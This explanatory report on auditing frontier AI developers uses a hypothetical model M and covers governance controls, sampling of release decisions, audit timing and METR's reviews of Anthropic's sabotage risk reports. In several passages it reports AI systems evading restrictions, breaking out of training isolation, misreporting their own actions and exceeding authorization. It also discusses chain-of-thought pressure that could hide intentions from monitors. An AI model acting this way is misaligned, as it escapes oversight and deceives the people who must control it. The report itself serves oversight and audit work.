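Lawmakers use training compute as a threshold because they can apply it before anyone has tested the model, and because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But a newer model can be better than its predecessor with less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on additional training of a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training if it had followed the earlier trend. Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably not repeat the drop, so GPT-5 doesn't show that training compute has stopped mattering.

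A figure for training compute also leaves out the compute used to run a model. Raising M's token budget could make it much better at hacking without changing the figure.

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes. A developer above 10^25 FLOP can contest the presumption about its model with evidence of what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). An auditor can similarly treat crossing the threshold as a reason to test M thoroughly. The case for testing M's hacking ability would be almost as strong if M had been just below the threshold.

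## Auditing decisions, security controls and safety culture

A governance audit examines who decided to release M, what those people knew, and whether anyone could have stopped them. The auditor can't learn this from test logs and hardware records, which can show only how the developer built and tested M. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) describes the aim of a governance audit as verifying that the right people make the right decisions with the right information. The paper also rates it as the cheapest kind of audit, because the auditor mostly reads documents and interviews people. Its findings stay valid longer than test results, because companies change their committees less often than their models.

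### Who can stop a release

The auditor first works out who can approve, delay or halt a release, and who can overrule them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of the company's directors. The decision needs approval from the board and the trust only when it depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other companies already create.

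An auditor can examine this arrangement before looking at any release. The officer approves releases, interprets the policy and receives reports that colleagues have broken it, so an employee who thinks the officer made a bad decision needs someone else to tell. Anthropic's staff can report anonymously or go to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and a board member receives any complaint about the officer's own conduct. An updated reporting policy, published in March 2026, also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. The auditor would still have to find out whether anyone uses these channels and what happens afterward.

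M's developer needs similar rules for exceptions and emergencies. The auditor would ask who can waive a test when a release is running late, and who can take M offline on a Sunday night. It would also ask whether a tester who objects to a result can appeal to someone above the product manager.

### Design and practice

A control is a rule, process or technical measure meant to reduce a risk. It can fail because it is badly designed or because people ignore it, and the auditor needs different evidence for each problem.

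| Control at M's developer | Is it well designed? | Do people follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Committee vote before release | Members see the full test results and can refuse without losing pay | Minutes and papers for a sample of releases |
| Exceptions to required tests | Someone outside the product team has to agree, and exceptions expire | The list of exceptions, and what happened when each expired |
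| Limited access to the weights | Only people who need the weights can reach them | Active accounts, compared with a list of people who have left or changed jobs |
| Incident response | A named person on duty can take M offline | Records of past incidents; an unannounced drill |
| Reporting channel | Staff can avoid the person they are complaining about | What the company did about earlier reports |

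Reading the rules alone can be very misleading. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit bureau Equifax, which had a major data breach in 2017. The company had documented its risks and had policies for handling incidents, but investigators found that attackers had exploited known security flaws it hadn't fixed. An auditor of M should therefore read the rule on access to the weights and also check whether a former employee's account still works.

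### Following M from test to approval

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) divides the evidence into four tiers. Structural evidence, such as organization charts and board minutes, shows how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as approval emails and internal reports, shows how it carries out those intentions. Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff and watching them work, and technical evidence comes from logs, models and live systems. The most limited review the paper describes uses only structural evidence, so it could confirm little more than that the minutes record a vote on M.

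A walkthrough provides stronger evidence. The auditor follows one piece of work from start to finish and notes who did what at each step. Suppose a walkthrough of M's cyberattack test produces this timeline:

| Date | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Test log | M fails all ten long break-ins, with 10 million tokens for each |
| March 3 | Support ticket | A tester asks to repeat the test with a larger budget |
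| March 4 | Summary for the committee | "M cannot carry out a full break-in"; no mention of the budget |
| March 5 | Support ticket | The launch manager closes the request: "Revisit after release" |
| March 6 | Minutes | The committee approves M on condition that the company monitors long hacking tasks |
| March 9 | Release log | M goes on sale |
| March 20 | System log | The monitoring begins |

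The claim "Our safety committee approved the release" is true, but the approval was conditional, and the company sold M for 11 days without meeting the condition. The committee also relied on a summary that presented ten failures on a small budget as a limit on what M can do. The person responsible for the launch date rejected a request that could have delayed it. The auditor would have missed most of this by reading only the minutes.

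The auditor then interviews the tester, the author of the summary, the launch manager and some committee members separately. Brundage and colleagues want interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams, to compare how people make decisions with what the policy requires. If the launch manager explains that everyone closes such requests in the last week before a release, the auditor has found a habit rather than one person's mistake, which is evidence about the company's safety culture.

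### How many releases to check

One walkthrough can show how a process fails but not how often. Suppose the company made 40 release decisions last year, including new versions and internal launches, and two of them skipped the release gate. The auditor doesn't know this and picks ten of the 40 at random.

The first of the two bad releases has a 30 in 40 chance of falling outside the sample. If it does, the second has a 29 in 39 chance. The auditor therefore has a (30/40) × (29/39), or 56 percent, chance of missing both and a 44 percent chance of finding at least one. A sample of 20 raises the chance of finding at least one to 76 percent. To reach 95 percent, the auditor would have to check 31 of the 40. With so few releases, it makes more sense to check all of them for a dated approval and do full walkthroughs of only a few.

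A clean sample of ten would also be weak evidence that violations are rare. Even if nine of the 40 releases had skipped the gate, the auditor would still have about a 5 percent chance of missing all nine.

Companies probably don't skip gates at random, so the auditor should also pick some releases deliberately, such as those that came out just after a competitor's launch or that needed an exception. These are more likely to reveal problems, but the auditor can't use them to estimate how common violations are across all 40.

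The auditor should select the 40 releases from the record of changes to the company's live systems, then look for the approval that matches each one. A sample taken from the committee's own files can't reveal a release that is missing from them. If the company refuses access to relevant records without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavorable conclusion, as auditors in other fields do.

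### Following the rules and having good ones

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which assess whether a company follows its own safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough for the risks. They propose voluntary compliance reviews by outsiders.

Even compliance can be hard to judge, because companies write many commitments loosely. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for instance, said the company "may" ask outside experts for input before certain decisions, a commitment it could hardly break. A reviewer can grade loose commitments as written, but two reviewers might reach different verdicts. The most thorough option Homewood and colleagues describe is to translate each commitment into specific controls and test a random selection of them. A promise to keep a safety case accurate after release might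 become a requirement for two named people to monitor it, a review of threats every quarter and a meeting after each release. Reviewers can check these controls far more easily. However, the company or a firm it hires would usually write them, and could turn a demanding promise into an easy checklist.

The proposal also leaves companies to decide what happens when a reviewer finds a violation. The company delays nothing in the minimal version, but in the more ambitious versions it postpones certain actions until it complies in key areas. The review might improve behavior in either case. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit.

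A compliance review also depends on which rules are in force. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

The current version commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures are at least as good. In other cases, Anthropic says it would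 "strongly consider" a pause.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the rewrite partly because tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It also said that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to provide the protections that future models would need. In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

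Critics saw the rewrite as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats it as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. He also conceded that people could easily think the policy was binding. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post said Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that it was. Both accounts may be accurate, since staff can describe a policy as firmer than its text. An auditor should therefore compare what employees tell outsiders with the company's written commitments.

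The competitive pressure Anthropic describes is real, but it doesn't make the new rules adequate, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. The policy lists the company's own plans separately from the measures it thinks the whole industry would need, and Anthropic says it can't commit to taking those industry-wide measures on its own. It also says it could have kept the old structure by defining future requirements so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. A reviewer who checked only compliance would not have objected to those easier requirements.

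Anthropic now promises a roughly annual outside review of its main procedural commitments, focused on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." If M's developer dropped a rule in February that would have blocked M's release in March, a reviewer using the March rules would find no violation. The reviewer should therefore report which version of the rules they used, which rules the company has weakened since the last review, and who approved the changes.

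### What security certificates cover

Many companies cite outside checks of their security and management, most often SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. SOC 2 is a report by an accounting firm on a service provider's controls over security and, if the provider chooses, related matters such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. An ISO 27001 certificate attests that an organization's system for managing information security meets the standard, which requires a process for identifying risks, choosing controls and reviewing them. ISO 42001 takes a similar approach to managing AI.

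If a recent Type 2 report covers the servers that hold M's weights, the auditor may not need to test every routine control on them again. But the company has a large say in the report's scope, and a report on its customer service platform might leave out the research cluster. Homewood and colleagues note that technology companies advertise their certification but usually share the underlying reports only under nondisclosure agreements, so most readers can't see what the assessors tested or which problems they found.

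None of the three establishes that M's weights are safe from a highly capable attacker. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) cites a RAND report that found frontier developers unable to defend against cyberattacks by advanced attackers. A company can meet a standard for managing security and still be unable to stop such attacks. A company's own standard can also leave out some attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard at the time had to address, partly because it thought the few employees capable of stealing a model didn't significantly affect the risk. An auditor who applied that standard would not have to test whether such an employee could copy the weights.

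The certificates also don't cover whether M stayed below the danger threshold or whether the committee had the right information. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

### What internal audit can add

Schuett argues that developers should have an internal audit department that reports directly to the board. He bases this on the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. In this model, teams that build and sell products manage the risks of their own work. Specialists in areas such as security and compliance support and challenge those teams. Internal auditors do neither job and tell the board how far it can trust what the others report.

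Directors need internal auditors because most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. The head of testing for M might tell the board that M is below the danger threshold, while the chief internal auditor tells the board that the test budget was too small to support that conclusion. Internal auditors can also attend meetings to see whether staff treat the safety framework as a formality, and they can receive reports from whistleblowers without sensitive information leaving the company.

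Anthropic's policy promises regular internal reviews but doesn't specify who will conduct them or whether the reviewers will report to the board. If they don't, managers could review their own decisions. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors even when the auditors report to the board, and that few people know both auditing and frontier AI.

An internal audit department can't replace outside auditors, but it can make their work much faster by giving them a list of controls, the results of earlier checks and a record of which problems management fixed. The unfixed problems may be the most useful information. If internal auditors warned in January that token budgets were too small, and the company still used a small budget to test M in March, an outside auditor has reason to doubt both the test and how managers respond to warnings. Outside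 auditors should repeat some of the internal checks before relying on the rest.

Gomez and colleagues favor having a permanent internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive documents can stay with the internal staff, who answer the specialists' questions about them. This protects secrets, but the specialists have to trust employees about evidence they can't see. A young company can start by outsourcing its entire internal audit, as the British bank Monzo did before bringing most of it in-house between 2018 and 2024.

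### What people don't write down or say

The chief executive and the head of product could agree by phone to release M before the committee meets. The minutes would then record a genuine vote on a question the two had already settled. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees who know reviewers will read their messages may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.

An auditor can look for indirect signs, such as a launch event booked before the vote or a delivery date already promised to a customer. The auditor can also ask how often the committee has refused or delayed a release. If it approved all 40, either every proposal was sound or the committee has little power, and the auditor would need to read its discussions to tell which. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to review major decisions as they happen. This makes it harder to invent a justification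 later, although people may speak more carefully when an auditor is present.

Interviews are less useful if managers choose who takes part and lawyers prepare them. The auditor should choose interviewees from the staff list, including junior employees, and also interview former employees where possible. It should ask about particular events, because someone who has memorized the release policy may still struggle to describe the last time a test result delayed a launch. Homewood and colleagues also list casual conversations with staff as evidence, since nobody can prepare for those.

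If employees raise no concerns in interviews, that is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Some will stay silent because they fear retaliation or think speaking up won't change anything. Others own shares in the company and would lose money if it delayed a release. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which people were willing to act dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward. The law can also discourage candor, because evidence that a company knew about a danger and did nothing could help someone sue it for negligence.

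Anonymous surveys, private interviews and protection from retaliation help staff speak openly to the auditor. The company can also explain in writing that its confidentiality agreements allow staff to talk to the auditor. But if only four people ran M's hacking tests, their manager could probably guess which of them complained. The auditor can protect that person by reporting the complaint only when a document or a second witness supports it, though this will leave some true complaints out of the report.

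## When in a model's life to audit

The release statement about M covers only what the developer did "before release." Suppose training ran from October 1 to December 29, and the developer's engineers began using M to write and run code on company servers on January 12. The hacking test took place on March 2, and customers got access on March 9. The statement would be accurate, even though staff had used M for seven weeks before anyone tested its hacking ability.

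An auditor could usefully examine the developer at six points in a calendar like this one.

| Point | Claim an auditor can check | Evidence that is hard to recover later | Decisions still open | Not yet knowable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | The developer has a plan for testing, containing and stopping the run | Forecasts and objections that staff wrote before seeing any results | Whether to train at all; size, data and scoring rules | What the model will be able to do |
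| During training | The run follows the plan and uses the declared data and compute | Intermediate checkpoints; live activity on the chips and network | Pausing, returning to an earlier checkpoint, changing the scoring | What the finished model will be able to do |
| Before internal deployment | Staff will get the model only with the stated limits and monitoring | The model's permissions on the day staff get access | Which staff get it, and with which tools | How it behaves over weeks of real work |
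| Before release | The final version is below the danger threshold | The exact system up for approval; what the committee knew when it voted | Releasing, delaying or restricting the model | How customers and criminals will use it |
| After release | The public system matches the tested one, and its safeguards work in use | Records of real use and attempted abuse | Tightening limits or withdrawing the model, unless the weights are public | Misuse that nobody has noticed |
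| After an incident | The company's account is right and its repair works | The state of the affected machines; fresh memories | Repairs, warnings to victims, a pause | Whether similar incidents went undetected |

### Evidence that doesn't last

After a training run ends, people find it hard to remember what they expected from it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the reinforcement learning guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 include written dissents and "pre-mortems," in which staff imagine that a run has gone wrong and explain why. An auditor who later finds a warning in these documents can ask what managers did about it.

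Checkpoints take up so much storage that even a developer with nothing to hide might delete most of them. If M's developer saved 1,000, the weights alone would fill 800 terabytes, and the extra data needed to resume training from each one could multiply that several times. If the developer deleted most of them by January, an auditor who arrived in March could no longer repeat segments of M's training. The two sides therefore have to agree before the run on what the developer will keep.

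Some claims about training are almost impossible to check from the finished model. OpenAI disclosed that in some of its reinforcement learning runs, AI graders had accidentally taken the model's chain of thought into account when scoring its work. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. To find out whether M's developer had made the same mistake, an auditor would need the grader settings from each run.

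The company may also never have created the evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. A later audit can't review monitoring alerts for the runs that weren't covered.

Reconstructing a model's behavior later is a poor substitute for observing it at the time. After a long-running model misbehaved during internal use, OpenAI replayed some of the old sessions with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehavior. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) cautions that the model might not repeat the same actions, because its behavior is partly random and OpenAI couldn't rebuild the original environment perfectly. OpenAI now recommends storing its agents' transcripts where they can't be edited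 later, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Such records matter most after an incident, because by the time an outside auditor starts work, the company has already decided which machines to shut down and which logs to keep. OpenAI's monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, while the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe give limited assurance within six to eight weeks.

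### Influence and information

Before training, an auditor can learn little about what a model will do but can influence almost every decision about it. The developer has already made most of those decisions by release, when the auditor can learn a great deal about the model.

M's training used 43.2 million chip-hours, which cost about $86 million at an assumed price of $2 each. An objection in September could save all of it, and one on day 60 of the run could save about $29 million. By March the developer has spent the money and set a launch date, and customers are waiting. The developer can still cancel, but the people who want M released can now base their case on a finished model instead of the forecast they had in September.

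Late findings do sometimes stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorized. Nobody could have measured either problem before training. However, Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and build later GPT-6 models from it, so dropping the release did not settle what would happen to the base model.

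A developer can reduce the trade-off by deciding in advance how it will respond to information that arrives later. Before training M, it might commit to pausing the run if any checkpoint completes a simulated break-in. An auditor could check in September that the rule exists and that someone has the authority to enforce it, then check during training whether the developer followed it.

Tests on smaller training runs can also provide evidence before a developer decides whether to start a large one. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested models at smaller scale to learn more about their behavior. Such tests help only to the extent that small runs predict large ones, and OpenAI warns that complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

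### What a check at release misses

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model built to work on a problem for very long periods had often looked for ways around restrictions when its staff used it. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a restriction, and OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not revealed the problem. OpenAI withdrew the model from staff, built new tests from the failures and later restored limited access. An audit held just before public release would have come after all of these events.

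Even an unreleased model can do damage if it has access to a company's code, passwords and network. During training it can also act on the outside world if its isolation fails, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist. The auditor could not learn from M's hacking test in March whether any of this had happened since October.

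The test before internal deployment therefore has to differ from the one before release. The company's engineers may use M without the customer filters, with a larger token budget and with permission to change the company's own software. The auditor would need to test M under those conditions, because a good result for the public chatbot is weak evidence of how an internal agent will behave when it can edit the code of its own monitoring system.

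METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers typically planned to test models during training and both before and after deployment. Companies have also given outsiders access to unfinished models. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o for several months before its launch, using versions from different stages of training.

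Formal requirements have often started later. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, but during development only for models with "Critical" capability. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied its main risk process to released models, and to internal models only in some cases involving models that get around human oversight. Gomez and colleagues found in December 2025 that outside assurance still largely did not cover internal use before release.

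OpenAI changed its rules after the summer's incidents. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Under a rule like that, M would have needed a review before January 12. The company conducts this review itself, so an outside auditor would still have to check whether it took place and what the reviewers saw.

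### How conclusions expire

An audit finding can become outdated even if M and its filters stay the same. Attackers may invent a technique that nobody knew about in March. Criminals may start using AI differently, which changes how much a given ability matters. Gomez and colleagues point out that in August 2025 Anthropic described attackers who used its model but closely directed operations themselves. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. A risk assessment from that August would have needed revision even if no model had changed.

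Brundage and colleagues say that conclusions at their lowest audit level have a "short half-life." If we assume, for illustration, that each week brings a 5 percent chance of a change that invalidates a finding, the chance that it still holds after *n* weeks is 0.95^*n*. That is about 51 percent after 13 weeks and 7 percent after a year. A finding that was good evidence at the time of the audit could therefore be nearly worthless a year later.

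If an auditor had signed a yearly report on OpenAI on August 31, 2025, it would have covered GPT-5, which came out that month. Within a year of GPT-5, OpenAI released at least five more models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol), an average of one about every ten weeks. For most of the year, the latest report would not have covered OpenAI's newest model.

The next report, due on August 31, 2026, would have had a worse gap. OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities but didn't release the model until September. An auditor who examined only released models would have left Astra out, and readers would have waited until August 2027 for a report that included it.

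Auditing more often takes more money and staff time. Brundage and colleagues estimate that four audits a year at AAL-2 would cost at least $4 million. Gomez and colleagues note that each round of interviews and document requests takes time from the people responsible for safety, and that formal quarterly audits are rare even in high-risk industries. They recommend quarterly audits mainly after serious incidents or for the riskiest areas, where an auditor needs to see whether a repair lasts.

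Brundage and colleagues instead match the frequency of each check to how quickly its subject changes. The auditor would examine the governance, safety culture and security of M's developer once or twice a year. A training run, a release, further training of a released model or an incident would trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would watch continuously for changes in M's settings and behavior. One lead auditor would combine the results, so even a single filter change could affect the yearly report's conclusions about M.

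Even systems much simpler than frontier models need automated checks after release. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) argues for audits during operation because companies regularly retrain AI systems after launch.

The scheme's weak point is its assumption that governance changes slowly. Anthropic dropped its original commitment to pause in February 2026, and OpenAI changed its rules for monitoring, isolation and internal deployment between July and November of that year. Gomez and colleagues note that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 in 2025, which can create whole departments that the last auditor never visited. A rewritten safety framework or a large reorganization should therefore also trigger a review.

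### What counts as a material change

Brundage and colleagues would use certificates to apply their rule that conclusions lapse when conditions change. M's certificate might name the checkpoint, the filters, the tools and a limit of 10 million tokens per task. If the developer raised the limit, the certificate would show as "under review" until the auditor had examined the effect. Similarly, an organization in aviation has to seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

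Accountants generally call an error material if it could influence the decisions of someone relying on the accounts, and they have numerical thresholds to guide them. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent, and each candidate so far misses something.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for dangerous-capability tests at least every time "effective" training compute doubled, according to a forum post titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Effective compute also accounts for better algorithms, but raw compute is enough to illustrate the rule. If the developer first tested M at 10^24 FLOP, it would test again at 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times that amount. The last test would come at 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, on day 60 of the 90-day run. Training ended at 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, before the next doubling, so the last third of the run would go untested unless the developer added a final test.

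The same rule would also miss small but dangerous additions. Training M on 10 billion tokens of successful hacking would increase its training compute by only 0.05 percent.

A rule based on capability avoids this. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has to revise its EU safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase risk, and has to reconsider them at least every six months for its most capable models. The rule covers the right kinds of change, but someone still has to decide how large a change must be to require a revision.

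One answer is to ask whether the change could reverse the audit's conclusion. A slightly better tool might not matter if M had failed every step of the simulated break-in, but it could take M past the danger threshold if M had completed nine of ten steps. The auditor would have to record how close M came to the threshold, since "below" describes both results.

Each update also has to be compared with the version the auditor tested. If a rule requires review only when an update raises M's score on short hacking exercises by 5 percentage points over the previous version, the company could release ten updates that each add 2 points, taking M from 45 to 65 percent without triggering a review.

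Setting a low trigger doesn't solve the problem, because it causes frequent false alarms. If a monitor gives M 200 new exercises of equal difficulty every day, chance alone will move M's score by 5 points or more about one day in six, even if M never changes. A 5-point trigger would therefore suspend the certificate about 60 times a year, and readers would soon stop paying attention to it. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against reacting too readily. Raising the trigger to 10 points cuts false alarms to about two a year, but a real rise of 5 points would then take about 11 days on average to set off an alarm.

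They also want companies to tell auditors about changes in advance. A company that would otherwise lose its certificate before a big sale has a reason to call a change minor. The auditor should therefore see the full list of changes, including those the company calls minor, and check a sample of them.

### Should training wait for a safety case?

A developer could also be required to justify a training run before starting or continuing it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long written safety cases in other safety-critical industries. Applying the idea to training stretches it, because the system doesn't fully exist yet.

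OpenAI moved toward this position in September 2026, after pausing work on its most capable models. In its guidelines, which cover only reinforcement learning, OpenAI asks for documented safeguards, evidence that the model behaves as intended, and approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI said this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, which it called "an aspirational north star," so the guidelines did not strictly require one. By November it had added safety cases to its process.

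On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed an industry-wide rule requiring developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that they cited the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's own pause as a reason for common standards.

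One proposal is to measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. An auditor could measure it on a checkpoint during training, using text the developer had never seen. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce its thresholds.

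Whether a run should wait for someone outside the company to agree remains an open question. The case for waiting is that training can harm people who never accepted the risk. Mowshowitz quotes Sean Heelan's view that reinforcement learning should go ahead only if the company can guarantee that it won't interfere with anyone else's systems, and that if this is hard to guarantee, that is the company's problem. Mowshowitz himself would tolerate some risk of limited damage that the company could pay for, but not a risk of catastrophic damage. He would also give the board and technical staff a veto, alongside the managers.

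OpenAI's restart partly supports the case for waiting. According to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on October 1, and three weeks later METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system. The announcement doesn't establish when they found the flaws or whether a model could have exploited them during training.

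The opposing argument is that nobody yet knows how to write a rigorous safety case for a frontier model. OpenAI concedes that it would be hard to match the standards of aviation or nuclear power. If auditors insisted on those standards, training might stop indefinitely. If they accepted much less, their approval could become a formality that makes a risky run look safe. A months-long review would also heavily burden a company whose competitors didn't have to wait. And an auditor who had approved a run would later have to judge a decision it had helped make. Gomez and colleagues raise a similar worry about internal auditors who check controls they recently helped design.

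Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argues that what matters is giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar, which isn't the same as a fixed delay, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Her approach suits the uncertainty of safety work better than a standard waiting period would, but someone still has to decide when the company has met the bar. Axios also notes that there is no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic will give themselves enough time.

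Outside assessors can also work while training continues. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Their first assessments focus on training and internal use. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the claims they will check: that training didn't reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests don't draw out such behavior, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An auditor who came only at release would have to reconstruct the events that the first and third claims concern. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it provides less access than Altman had promised.

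This arrangement gathers evidence while it is fresh, but it doesn't by itself require a developer to delay a run. A narrower requirement, to wait only for tests of isolation and monitoring, might be practical sooner. OpenAI says it relies more on these two safeguards during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave. Outsiders can test both before a run begins, for example by trying to reach the internet from inside the training environment or by checking whether a staged escape attempt sets off an alarm. M's developer could wait for those results in September and leave the harder question of how M behaves to reviews at later checkpoints.

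## What outside reviews of AI companies have found so far

Nobody has yet published an audit of a whole frontier AI company. The closest precedents are reviews of a single thing, such as a risk report, a testing method or an incident. METR, the nonprofit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of them. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts free use of the companies' models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

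### Anthropic's risk reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage from the company's deployed models was very low but not zero. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR for a public opinion on the report's argument.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR read the report without redactions, a draft review by another team at Anthropic, and samples of data from earlier tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm or reject each item on a list of assumptions that its analysis depended on, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. METR then wanted to put the same questions to employees who hadn't seen the company's answers.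 Anthropic let METR contact staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account broadly matched the company's.

The list of assumptions led to a correction. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on Claude Opus 4's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This mattered because Anthropic argued that the model couldn't carry out a complex plot without leaving traces in its reasoning. METR thought such pressure could have taught the model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning, even if it never planned to deceive anyone, and that Anthropic was probably overconfident about catching this.

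METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 was too unreliable on long tasks to do much damage. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic addressed many of METR's criticisms before publication. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor, some of them new.

METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, which the company used to argue that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap over an earlier model. METR also had to assume that many of Anthropic's other answers were honest. It said its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. Even the correction about the chain of thought depended on Anthropic investigating its first answer and admitting that the answer might be wrong.

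METR reviewed two more Anthropic reports in the first half of 2026. For the March review of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared five passages cut from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). In May, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on catastrophic risk from AI automating research (METR, 2026). Much of that section's evidence came from internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic summarized but did not publish. METR writes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

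Anthropic prepared revisions during both reviews, so METR published one opinion on the original text and another on the revised one. METR also warned that the final public wording might differ from what it had read. Anyone citing these reviews therefore has to check which version each opinion covers.

### OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss

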